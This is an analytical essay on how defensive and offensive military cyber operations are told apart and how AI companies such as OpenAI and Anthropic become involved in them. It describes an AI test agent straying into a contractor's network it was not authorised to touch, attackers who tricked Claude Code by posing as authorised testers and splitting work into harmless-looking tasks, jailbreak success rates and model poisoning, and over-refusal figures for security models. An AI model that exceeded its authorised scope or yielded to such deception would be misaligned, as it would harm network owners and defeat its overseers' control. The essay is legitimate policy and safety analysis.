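**Attacking one's own network.** An army team breaks into a depot's server through the upload page to see whether anyone notices. Its commands may be identical to a real intruder's, but the operation is defensive because the army owns the server and has agreed to the test. Purpose and consent can conflict when the team's AI agent finds a connection to the haulage contractor's computers. The aim is still to protect the depots, but the contractor hasn't agreed to anything. If the agent follows the connection, it goes beyond what anyone has authorised, even if nobody meant it to.

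Searching an ally's network by invitation is defensive because the ally has consented, although the ownership test would classify it as offensive. American doctrine can also treat this work as an internal defensive measure, because an ally's network counts as friendly territory once a commander has orders to protect it. A defence ministry can let a team into its own systems, but it can't necessarily consent for the private telephone company that carries its traffic. The team will also learn where the ally's network is weak, and using that knowledge later to get in without an invitation would be espionage.

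**Disabling an attacker's server abroad** looks offensive judged by ownership, consent and immediate effect, and defensive only by its aim. American doctrine classifies the operation by its aim, so it is a defensive response if it is meant to stop a current or imminent threat. If the depots were already safe and the army wiped the server to make a rival spend time and money, the same commands would be an offensive operation, so the commands alone don't show which it is.

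An operation with a protective aim may still not count as defensive. Around the 2018 US midterm elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posted divisive political messages on social media. Officials presented this as protecting the election, but posting messages is different from breaking into a protected network, so the operation does not fit the doctrine's definition of a defensive response well.

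The agent built an exploit to prove that the flaw in the parts program was real. The exploit was a harmless file used on a private copy of the program, so it raises no objection over ownership or consent, and its effect is trivial. But the tests of ownership, consent and effect are meant for operations, and a file on an engineer's disk isn't one yet. Whether the file serves defence or attack depends mostly on what someone does with it afterwards.

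An exploit's design gives some evidence of its purpose. If a flaw lets a file be written to the wrong place, the agent only has to show that this can happen to prove the flaw exists. Making the file hide from security software and survive a restart goes beyond that proof. The agent may have a legitimate reason for adding these features, such as testing whether the security software works, so a reviewer would need to ask what they were for.

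**Mapping a foreign power grid in peacetime.** A team can collect published maps and equipment manuals without entering any network. If it enters the grid operator's network without consent and copies diagrams of the control systems, that is espionage in everyday terms, even if the power supply is not disrupted. If a military team does this to prepare for a possible strike, American doctrine treats it as exploitation in support of an offensive mission. If the NSA does it to learn about the country's energy supply, it is foreign intelligence. The label depends on the team's authority and aim, neither of which the grid operator can see.

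American agencies had to infer the aim of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese state, from its behaviour. In February 2024 they judged that the group was preparing for disruptive attacks on American infrastructure, partly because its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary intelligence gathering. China denied involvement. The agencies' conclusion was a judgement about probabilities, and a country that found an American team in its own power grid could reason in the same way.

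### The Crossed Swords exercise

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) is a multinational research and training centre in Tallinn, Estonia. It is separate from NATO's communications agency, NCIA. The centre's best-known exercise, Locked Shields, trains people to protect national systems and critical infrastructure. More than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations took part in 2026, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026).

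Crossed Swords is a smaller exercise that includes attack. It ran from 2 to 6 November 2026, with over 250 participants from more than 40 countries. In a release quoted at length in an otherwise speculative blog post by Mark (2026), *NATO Conducted A Cyberattack Exercise Called "Crossed Swords"*, the centre said that commanders would practise "managing offensive and defensive cyberspace capabilities". Participants would learn to coordinate cyber operations with physical military action, and the organisers linked the exercise with one for special forces.

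Earlier descriptions put even more weight on offence. In December 2023, NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, said that year's Crossed Swords exercise would train specialists in "full-spectrum offensive cyber operations". Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* reported that the 2025 exercise covered both defence and full-spectrum offence, and that the centre's director had called for strong offensive capabilities. But Dall and Hladky, who ran the 2025 exercise, called it a "comprehensive cyber defence exercise". Their slides gave the motto "Sharpen in Peace, Strike in Conflict" and listed offensive cyber units among the participants.

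The role of AI grew considerably between the two exercises. In 2025 the organisers ran openly available models on their own small server. Planners first worked without AI, then used the models to search and summarise planning documents. Fox and Lion reported that in 2026 participants used OpenAI's Daybreak programme to build, deploy and evaluate agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. Tucker (2026) wrote in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI helped NATO operators do this. In *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, Kovacs (2026) described the agents and Daybreak as part of "offensive cyber operations training".

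OpenAI describes Daybreak as a programme for "authorized security work". The exercise can meet that description if "authorized" means that the owners of the networks agree, since participants attack practice systems that the organisers set up for the purpose. Any damage also stays within the exercise. But its aim makes the case difficult, because some participants are learning to do the same things in an adversary's network.

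Attack training can also serve defence. Crossed Swords trains the specialists who play the attackers in Locked Shields, and thousands of defenders benefit if those attackers are skilled. But NATO relies on member countries to volunteer their offensive cyber capabilities when it needs them, so participants may also use their skills in national operations. The exercise's aim is therefore both defensive and offensive. The public accounts don't establish which tasks the participants gave their agents, so Daybreak's presence doesn't prove that OpenAI's models carried out the attacks there.

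### What "proactive cyber defense" could mean

OpenAI's 2025 announcement of its Pentagon contract uses the phrase "proactive cyber defense", which isn't one of the Joint Chiefs' mission categories. The phrase's meaning depends on the test used to tell defensive and offensive operations apart.

If work is classified by whose network it touches, defensive work would include reviewing the department's software, searching its logs for intruders and fixing weak settings before anyone exploits them. It would exclude all work in foreign networks. DCDC uses the term in much this way when it describes "proactive, threat-informed steps to reduce cyber risk" across the department's network.

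If consent is the test, the phrase could also include a hunt for intruders in an ally's network, or an agreed attack on a contractor's systems to find weaknesses. It still couldn't include entering the intruder's rented server without permission.

Judging an operation by its immediate effect would rule out wiping the server, because that destroys something. It might allow copying the intruder's files, because nothing breaks, although this is espionage in the everyday sense. Judging by the aim allows much more. Under American doctrine, defensive operations could include disabling a foreign server to stop an imminent attack. They could not include shutting down a foreign air defence system so that bombers could get through, because the aim would no longer be to protect a network.

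Legal authority is little help in telling defensive work from offensive work, because a contract to develop prototypes doesn't authorise anyone to enter a foreign network. The people using the finished tool would need separate orders to do that. An engineer could build a tool entirely within the contract, and a military unit could later use it under a different authority.

The context favours a narrow reading of cyber defence. OpenAI presented it as an example of how AI could improve the department's "administrative operations" and said that all uses had to follow its usage policies. The Pentagon's contract notice referred more broadly to "warfighting and enterprise domains", but it described the whole contract, not just the cyber work.

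Other governments use similar language for more intrusive work. Japan's "active cyber defence" law, passed in May 2025, lets the authorities enter and disable servers that attackers are using. OpenAI probably meant something closer to DCDC's usage, but the phrase alone doesn't rule out the Japanese one. Adding a qualifier such as "on networks that the department owns or has permission to enter" would have ruled it out.

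## From supplying a model to taking part in an operation

If the army with the 60 depots used an AI model to enter the intruder's server abroad, the company that made the model might first hear of the operation from a newspaper, or it might have an employee sitting beside the operators to repair the agent whenever it got stuck. A press release could describe either arrangement as support for the army's cyber work, although the company's knowledge, control and responsibility differ greatly between the two.

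### Four degrees of involvement

A company is least involved when it sells a defence agency general access to a model. The agency gets the same model as other customers, or a version offered to all vetted defenders, and its own staff decide how to use it. How much the company knows about that use depends largely on where the model runs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had tricked its coding agent, Claude Code, into breaking into companies and government agencies. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of how the model wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic could presumably give this much detail because it ran the service the attackers used. On a classified network, a company may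 see no such activity unless the agency lets company staff look at the records.

The company's control also depends on where the model runs. If the company hosts the model, it can block a request or close an account, but if it delivers a copy to the army's own computers, it controls only the safeguards it built in and any updates it sends later. The company is responsible for the product and for its own compliance with the law, but ordinarily not for an operation it knew nothing about.

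A company becomes more involved when it adapts a model for an agency. It might remove some safeguards, train the model on the agency's data, or write software that connects the model to the agency's tools. The company can learn something about the purpose from the request. If the army asks an engineer to make an agent read 60 log formats, the engineer can guess that the job is defensive. If it asks for an agent that security software can't detect, the engineer has good reason to ask why. The company still may not know the target or the date, but it can refuse to build a feature, and it would struggle to claim surprise at a use that was obvious from the specification.

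Some companies also provide forward-deployed engineers, employees who work inside a customer's organisation to adapt and support a product. These engineers may see the agency's work every day, including its targets, but secrecy rules may forbid them to tell their managers at the company about it. The company can limit their tasks or withdraw them, but the agency's officers still direct the operation.

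At the highest degree of involvement, the company carries out operations for the government. Its staff, or agents they run, enter the foreign server under government orders. The company knows the target and the method, controls each step, and is responsible for staying within its orders. The government is also responsible, because international law generally treats what a company does on a state's instructions as an act of that state.

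| Degree | What the company knows | What it controls | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| General access | Who the customer is; individual requests only if it can monitor them | Safeguards and updates; access too, if it hosts the model | The product and its own compliance with the law |
| Adaptation | The kind of task the agency has in mind | Which features it builds | The above, and whether the adapted version does what it promised |
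| Embedded engineers | Potentially much of the daily work, though secrecy may keep it from managers | Its employees' tasks, and whether they stay | The above, and its employees' conduct |
| Operations for the government | The target, the method and much of the result | The individual steps, within its orders | The above, and staying within those orders |

These degrees measure how close a company is to an operation, in defensive work as well as offensive. A company whose engineers install patches at the depots is more closely involved than one that sells general model access to a unit that attacks foreign networks, even though the patching is far less likely to harm anyone.

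An agency can also adapt a model itself. The Army's Task Force Lexington builds its agents with its own soldiers and civilians, so the supplier of the underlying model may know little about what the agents are for. By contrast, the help that Tucker reported OpenAI giving NATO operators at Crossed Swords went beyond general access.

### The NSA and Claude Mythos

The best-known case of an AI company coming close to offensive work involves Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but held back a general release. It gave about 40 organisations early access through Project Glasswing and named only 12 of them. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited a source who said the NSA was among the unnamed organisations. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the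 NSA did not respond.

The NSA seems to have used Mythos first for defence. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the agency tried Mythos on its own systems before testing Microsoft's software for vulnerabilities. That software runs on both American and foreign networks, so the later testing could have served defence, espionage or both.

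In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The remark caused alarm, but a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the official said the work was part of a security test in which authorised staff attack their own networks to find weaknesses.

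Early that month, the Financial Times had reported that about six forward-deployed Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, wrote that two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for infiltrating networks in countries such as China or Iran. The engineers were customising the model and guiding its use, and Curry added that they were building custom applications. If the report is right, Anthropic was doing much more than selling access to the model.

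Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* noted that the sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with any active operations. The sources' remark about China and Iran concerned what the model could be good for, not whether the NSA had already used it to break in there. Accounts of the report blurred this difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* described the NSA as already using Mythos for offensive operations, while Curry wrote that it had begun "exploring" this. All these outlets relied on the Financial Times, so their coverage does not independently confirm the report.

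The NSA would not confirm or deny the arrangement, and Anthropic did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch, according to Paganini. The department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the NSA and Anthropic both had reasons to avoid discussing it.

The New York Times published a partly independent account in August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials told the Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the US military's network defences and looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described tests of whether the model could hack into highly protected foreign networks.

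This supports the claim that the NSA's interest in Mythos went beyond defence. However, looking for weaknesses could mean studying a network from outside or entering it, and the officials did not describe a completed intrusion. The article did not mention Anthropic's engineers, so the claim that they were present still depends on the Financial Times' anonymous sources.

In June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company pulled back Mythos 5, a newer version of the model. Two people told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost access to it. One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said the NSA's testing teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The NSA may therefore have had several arrangements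 at once, with general access for its testing teams and closer support from Anthropic elsewhere.

The administration lifted the restriction after about two weeks, but the episode showed that an agency can lose a model in the middle of its work because of an unrelated dispute. An agency planning an operation over several months has good reason to want a substitute ready.

### Cyber Command's interchangeable models

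Cyber Command planned for this problem by trying not to depend on any one supplier. In spring 2026 Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then its chief AI officer, described infrastructure that would let operators switch between models regardless of who made them. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, Novotny said operators might even want "an open-source made-in-China model". The command wanted the strongest models available, with "no politics".

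Novotny's job was to bring AI into both offensive and defensive operations. Asked about the danger to civilian infrastructure, the general gave the example "If we train a model to go hack an entire country" and said the command would know in advance about hospitals and schools. The example was hypothetical, but it shows that a senior official was willing to discuss having the command itself train a model for attack. Novotny also ruled out releasing a tool with no human in control.

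If models were interchangeable, suppliers would tend to provide only general access to them. Cyber Command's own staff would connect each model to their tools and decide what to use it for. If they ran an openly available model on their own computers, its developer might not know that the command was using it and could not withdraw it. A Chinese developer could thus help an American operation without selling anything to the United States.

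Switching also weakens a company's influence over the command, since operators could move to a rival's model if the company refused a request. But two models may make different mistakes with the same tools, so the command would have to repeat its tests after each switch. An openly available model could also contain hidden faults. The Lieber Institute's article cites research showing that even small amounts of malicious training data can poison a language model, and a user may not notice until an input triggers the fault. If the Financial Times was right about the engineers at the NSA, agencies may also still want a supplier's own staff for their most specialised work.

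The command's budget request suggests that it plans to go well beyond small trials. Its request for AI rose nearly 28-fold in a single year, from $5 million to $138 million, but it started from almost nothing because 2026 was the first year it had dedicated money for AI. The new request is still below the $200 million ceiling of each of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype contracts with AI developers, and Congress can cut it.

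The command was using its first dedicated funds to try out commercial AI and to build the infrastructure for switching between models. The justification that Matishak quoted from the 2027 documents does not divide the money between defence and offence. Rear Admiral Ronzelle Green succeeded Novotny in September 2026. People who spoke to Matishak wanted Green to bring the command's scattered AI projects together, which could make the spending easier to follow, at least for people inside the command.

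### The March strategy and the August memorandum

When a company sells models or places engineers, the government still carries out the operation. In 2026 the Trump administration began to let private companies carry out some operations themselves. In its cyber strategy, published in March, the administration promised to "unleash the private sector" by rewarding companies that help find and interfere with hostile networks (Paul, Weiss, *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*). *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026) reports that the strategy also called for using the full range of defensive and offensive capabilities against cybercriminals and other adversaries.

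The Pentagon was preparing its own cyber strategy. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a plan emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

According to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026), US law has historically barred companies from "hacking back", and businesses, scholars and politicians have argued about the bar. Hacking back means entering an attacker's systems to retaliate or limit the damage. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump issued on 12 August 2026, orders the government to create a supervised way around the bar, through a programme in which vetted American companies can run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups.

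This is a law enforcement programme. The National Coordination Center, part of the Homeland Security Task Force, manages it. Two directors oversee it, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, and companies contract with one of those departments. The programme must coordinate with the Department of Defense, among other bodies, so that operations do not conflict, but the public text gives the Department of Defense no part in approving them. The memorandum still matters for defence work because it is the most detailed public American plan for companies to act as operators.

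The memorandum defines two kinds of operation. In a Cyber Surveillance Operation, operators enter a system without the owner's permission, mainly to collect information, and try to remain undetected. The operation may include temporary disruption, provided that this is not intended to cause physical effects or make the system less usable. Except when the purpose is law enforcement, this is in practice cyber espionage. A Cyber Effects Operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or the information on them, and is an offensive operation in the ordinary sense.

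Suppose a criminal gang controls the server that received the depots' passwords. The haulage contractor gives the address the malware contacted to a security company in the programme. They do this under a commercial agreement, which the security company must disclose to the government. The security company proposes to enter the server and copy the list of other victims. Officials check that the gang is a permitted target and that no other agency is already watching the server. The directors review the plan and must approve it in writing before the company acts.

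The company then enters the server. If it discovers that the machine is in Ohio, or that an American controls it, it must stop, follow procedures that limit what it does with the information it collected, and notify the coordination centre. Otherwise, it can submit another plan to wipe the disk. The directors could not approve that plan if the gang had hijacked a hospital's server and the wipe would probably shut down equipment that keeps patients alive. The memorandum bars them from approving operations with "Critical Outcomes", meaning those likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

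The public text doesn't say whether a more senior official could approve such an operation. A classified annex sets further rules for the programme's workflow and for choosing targets.

The choice of targets may cause trouble because the line between criminals and governments is often unclear. The programme permits action against any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests, unless the group is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that mostly steals for profit but sometimes works for its country's intelligence service could therefore qualify. If an American company wiped the gang's servers on Washington's orders, the government that protects the gang might see this as an act of the United States.

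Companies can propose the operations they will then carry out, so a company that earns more with each approved operation would have reason to propose many. Requiring written approval helps guard against this, provided that officials have enough time and technical skill to question each plan. The Justice and Homeland Security departments may also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract.

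The memorandum does not address much of the risk a company would take on. It requires the programme to comply with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which exempts lawfully authorised law enforcement work, but it contains no promise to pay a company's legal costs or cover its losses. American approval would not stop another country from prosecuting an employee who entered a computer on its territory. The think tank CSIS, in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, judged that the memorandum lacked details that would decide whether the effort succeeded.

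No AI developer is known to have joined the programme. In mid-October the administration was still working to fill the programme's leadership posts and had not decided how to pay or protect participants, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The directors must report on the programme's status within 180 days of the memorandum, by early February 2027.

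The entry requirements include a proven record in cyber operations, which probably suits security contractors better than companies that mainly build models. An AI developer could still be involved indirectly. If a participating company used an ordinary commercial model to plan how to break into the gang's server, the developer would have sold only general access to a customer carrying out operations for the government. The developer might not know about the operation unless it monitored the customer's requests or the customer told it.

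### When a civilian loses protection from attack

An employee who enters a gang's server in peacetime may risk arrest abroad, but an engineer who helps with a military operation during an armed conflict may face the greater danger of becoming a lawful target. The law of armed conflict protects civilians from deliberate attack, but Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions removes that protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic rule.

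Employees of an AI company are civilians, even if they work on a military base. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published guidance on when a civilian's act counts as direct participation, which the Lieber Institute's article summarises. The act must meet all of three criteria:

1. **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm the military operations or capacity of a party to the conflict. The ICRC guidance also counts death, injury or destruction inflicted on protected people or objects.
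2. **Direct causation:** there is a direct causal link between the act and the harm.
3. **Belligerent nexus:** the act is specifically designed to support one party to the conflict and harm another.

Experts disagree about both the criteria and how to apply them. Suppose an American engineer at Fort Meade teaches analysts to use a model while the United States is at war with another country. The training may eventually help the analysts attack the enemy, but too many decisions lie between the training and an attack for the training to be a direct cause of harm. General work on improving a model would usually not be a direct cause either.

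In March a military team uses the model to disable the enemy's air defence network. The agent cannot get past an unfamiliar control system, and the engineer rewrites one of its tools during the operation so it can continue. The engineer's work now forms part of a particular attack, harms the enemy's military capacity, and helps one side against the other. That work probably meets all three criteria, even if the engineer never typed a command on the enemy's network and only wanted to fix a software fault.

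An AI company's engineer who patches the spare-parts software at an army depot helps the army but doesn't directly harm the enemy, so this work is unlikely to count as direct participation in hostilities. Espionage is harder to classify. Copying a foreign ministry's letters for general intelligence may be too remote from any fighting to count, but finding a missile battery's position for an air strike that night could count as part of the strike.

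The rule applies only during an armed conflict, so its relevance to the reported work at the NSA depends on which country was targeted. In 2026 the United States was at war with Iran but not with China. Helping the NSA enter a Chinese network in peacetime could cause a serious diplomatic dispute, but it would not make an Anthropic engineer a lawful target under this rule. The question could arise for work against Iran, and the answer would depend on whether an engineer contributed directly to a particular military operation. The Financial Times' sources could not establish that.

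The Army Cyber Institute, a US Army research centre, and the Netherlands Defence Academy discussed such cases with scholars at an online workshop on 12 and 13 November 2025. Most participants agreed that someone who has stopped controlling or overseeing an AI tool is no longer taking part in hostilities, even if that person built it. They compared this to a civilian who plants a roadside bomb and then leaves. They made an exception for someone known or reasonably expected to repeat such acts.

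They disagreed about when forward-deployed engineers lose protection. Some thought an engineer loses it only while modifying, retraining or updating the system. Others thought the loss lasts as long as the engineer is available to update the system, which could be the whole contract. An engineer who has a one-year contract and updates an attack tool on ten afternoons would lose protection on those afternoons under the narrower reading, but could lose it for the whole year, including weekends at home, under the broader one.

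The broader reading has some logic, because an engineer on call can keep a weapon working just as a mechanic on duty can. But it makes people targetable for what they might do, which would include the many civilian contractors available to repair equipment that armies use in war. The narrower reading fits the words "for such time" more closely, but an enemy would find it hard to apply because they would rarely know when the engineer was working on the tool.

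Most participants thought that a person's location is irrelevant to whether they are taking a direct part in hostilities, so an engineer working from another country could also lose protection from attack. They doubted that a state would attack someone in a country outside the conflict, because this would raise separate legal problems, such as violating that country's sovereignty.

Embedded engineers may also influence whether an attack is lawful. A commander who can't judge how an AI tool will behave may ask the engineer who has been monitoring it, and the engineer's answer could affect the decision to go ahead. Participants said that the private sector largely lacks knowledge of the law of armed conflict. They wanted governments to explain the rules to companies and their engineers, but stressed that this would not relieve commanders of their legal duties.

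## Why one model serves both defence and attack

The engineer who patches the spare-parts software and the engineer who helps disable an air defence network may both be using the same AI model. Companies cannot easily build a separate model for each job because defence and attack have several steps in common, and a model that can do these steps for a defender can also do them for an intruder.

### Shared and unshared tasks

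The flaw in the depots' parts program let an uploaded file be saved in the wrong folder. The table compares what an engineer and an intruder would do with it.

| Task | Engineer | Intruder | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Follows uploaded files through the program | Does the same with a copy of the program | Both |
| Finding the flaw | Notices that nothing checks where items end up | Notices the same thing | Both |
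| Proving that someone could use it | Uploads a test file to a private copy | Tries it on a private copy before risking the real server | Both |
| Writing and installing a fix | Adds the check and updates 60 depots | Has no use for this | Defender |
| Staying hidden | Needs this only in an agreed test attack | Tries not to set off alerts | Mostly the attacker |
| Stealing data or doing damage | Has no use for this | Copies files or wipes disks | Attacker |

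Defenders and attackers start with the same tasks, and until someone has proved the flaw, an observer who saw only the work could not tell which side was doing it. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* notes that efficient flaw-finding is useful to software developers, but that malicious actors can use the same flaws to break into systems. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also warned that attackers could now discover and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a scale "once unimaginable".

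Companies sell tasks common to defence and attack together with tasks that serve only one of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber could analyse large bodies of code, check whether likely vulnerabilities were real, and write and test patches. An attacker could also use the code analysis and vulnerability checks, but not the patches.

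Even a published patch can help an attacker a little, because it shows which lines of the program were wrong. A model that can explain the patch can also help someone attack a server that doesn't have it yet.

### Whether a model could be good at defence alone

According to one argument, a company can make a model strong at both defence and attack or weak at both, but it cannot make one that is strong at defence and useless for attack. The first premise is that much of defence consists of finding flaws and proving that they are real, and a model that does this well will also be good at exploiting them. The second is that the company cannot simply refuse to help attackers, because a request seldom reveals what the user wants the answer for, and refusing everyone would take the tool away from defenders too.

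Good evidence suggests that skill at finding flaws carries over to exploiting them, though the two skills aren't identical. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model was better at both than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the company gave Astra known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and asked it to build exploits. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

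Extra training can separate the skills of finding and exploiting flaws to some extent. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol, more training in exploit work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), this version was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one test, but worse in a test of finding and reporting flaws. The company thought the weaker result came partly from shorter reports, so it may be weak evidence of the model's ability to find flaws.

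A company could perhaps train a model that, like a static analyser, finds flaws but cannot exploit them. Such a model would be safer but much less useful for defence, because it could not prove that its findings were real and engineers would have to rule out the false alarms themselves.

A single request seldom reveals its purpose. "Find any place where this program writes a file outside its folder" could come from an army engineer or an intruder. Users can also lie. The attackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 posed as a security company doing authorised tests, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

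A whole session reveals more about a user's intent than a single message does. An agent that tests a flaw on a private copy of the software and then writes a patch is probably working for a defender, while one that tries the flaw on a stranger's server probably isn't. Companies can also consider who is asking. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk.

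A user's identity is weaker evidence of its purpose when the user is a defence agency. If a bank's security team asks for help with a flaw in the bank's own software, its identity is good evidence that it wants to fix the flaw. An NSA analyst who asks about a flaw in a widely used email server might want to protect American offices or read a foreign ministry's email. The company could verify the analyst's identity and still not know which, and on a classified network it may not see the session either.

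OpenAI accepts the claim that filters on the shared tasks also block defenders. In *Path to Astra*, the company warned that extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and said it expected this to happen more at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

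### OpenAI's response rates of August 2026

OpenAI published figures on refusals when it released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026. It had written a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login, and counted how often each model responded. It tested Sol in its standard form and through Daybreak Blue, the less permissive of two kinds of access for vetted users.

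| Model and access | Safeguards | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Trained refusals and the company's filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Trained refusals, without those filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier security model | Fewer trained refusals | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Fewer still | 95.0% |

Turning off the filters raised the share of requests Sol answered by only half a percentage point. The filters may well have caught many of the same requests, but Sol's training made it refuse almost all of them even without the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on Sol but answered nearly every request, so the large difference between the two models came from further training.

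Sol had the skill to build exploits despite its low figures. OpenAI compared Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on four tests of ability, and each won two. One of Sol's wins was in the harder of two exploit-building tests, where it did best under the standard limit on the number of steps. Sol was running with Daybreak Blue access, so the version that answered 2% of the advanced requests did better on this test than the model that answered 95%. A controlled exercise may set off fewer of Sol's trained refusals than a bare request for an attack tool.

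A company can therefore change either a model's safeguards or its capability without much changing the other. A user who got only refusals from the public version of Sol would learn almost nothing about what a defence agency could do with the same model under different terms.

The figures are limited because OpenAI chose the requests itself and counted responses rather than working exploits. All the requests were advanced, so the 1.5% rate does not apply to ordinary work such as reviewing code for flaws. The figures also do not show how many of the refused requests a real defender would have needed to make. There must have been some, because OpenAI said security researchers had complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was already open only to vetted users.

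### Restricting only the attacker's tasks

A good reply to the argument from dual use is that a company could let everyone do the shared tasks, such as looking for flaws and writing patches, and refuse only requests to hide from security software, steal data or damage machines. This would have little effect on most defenders.

OpenAI took a more cautious approach when it released Astra in September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model would review code for security but not create exploits. This limit falls between finding a flaw and proving that it matters, two tasks that defence and attack share. Defenders outside the company's trusted programme could get a list of suspected flaws from Astra but would have to confirm them another way.

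Agents make the reply more practical, because software can restrict what an agent does as well as what it writes. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and to enforce those limits with permissions. Such limits would stop the army's test agent from following a connection into the haulage contractor's computers. But the customer writes the list of authorised systems, so a military team ordered to enter a foreign network could add that network to the list.

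Trained refusals can also fail. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts aren't independent and the company's filters and monitoring might catch the person first, but it helps explain why a company needs more than one kind of safeguard.

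The restrictions' effect depends mostly on the attacker's skill. A beginner needs help with every task, so a model that refuses the last few may prevent the attack. A skilled group can take a proven flaw and do the remaining tasks itself, or give them to an openly available model without these restrictions.

A state's intelligence service already has people and tools for staying hidden and copying files, but new flaws are harder to find. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes new kinds of cyber operation, including those that use zero-days, as "unpredictable and scarce". A model that only found and proved flaws would therefore give the service what it most lacks. Restricting attackers' tasks, such as hiding and copying files, would hinder amateur criminals a great deal but the NSA and its foreign counterparts very little.

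### The "High" and "Critical" ratings

How much of an attack a model can carry out by itself also matters. OpenAI's own scale for this measures what a model could do, ignoring its safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* has a single cybersecurity category, which covers a model's ability to help with both "cyberdefense and cyberoffense", so OpenAI has no separate rating for defence.

A model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

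A model is rated **Critical** if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise a new attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

According to OpenAI's summary, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while a Critical model could create unprecedented ones. "Severe harm" here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

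OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, its first model to receive that rating. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it judged the strengthened safeguards good enough to go ahead. OpenAI set the thresholds, did much of the testing and decided when its own safeguards were sufficient.

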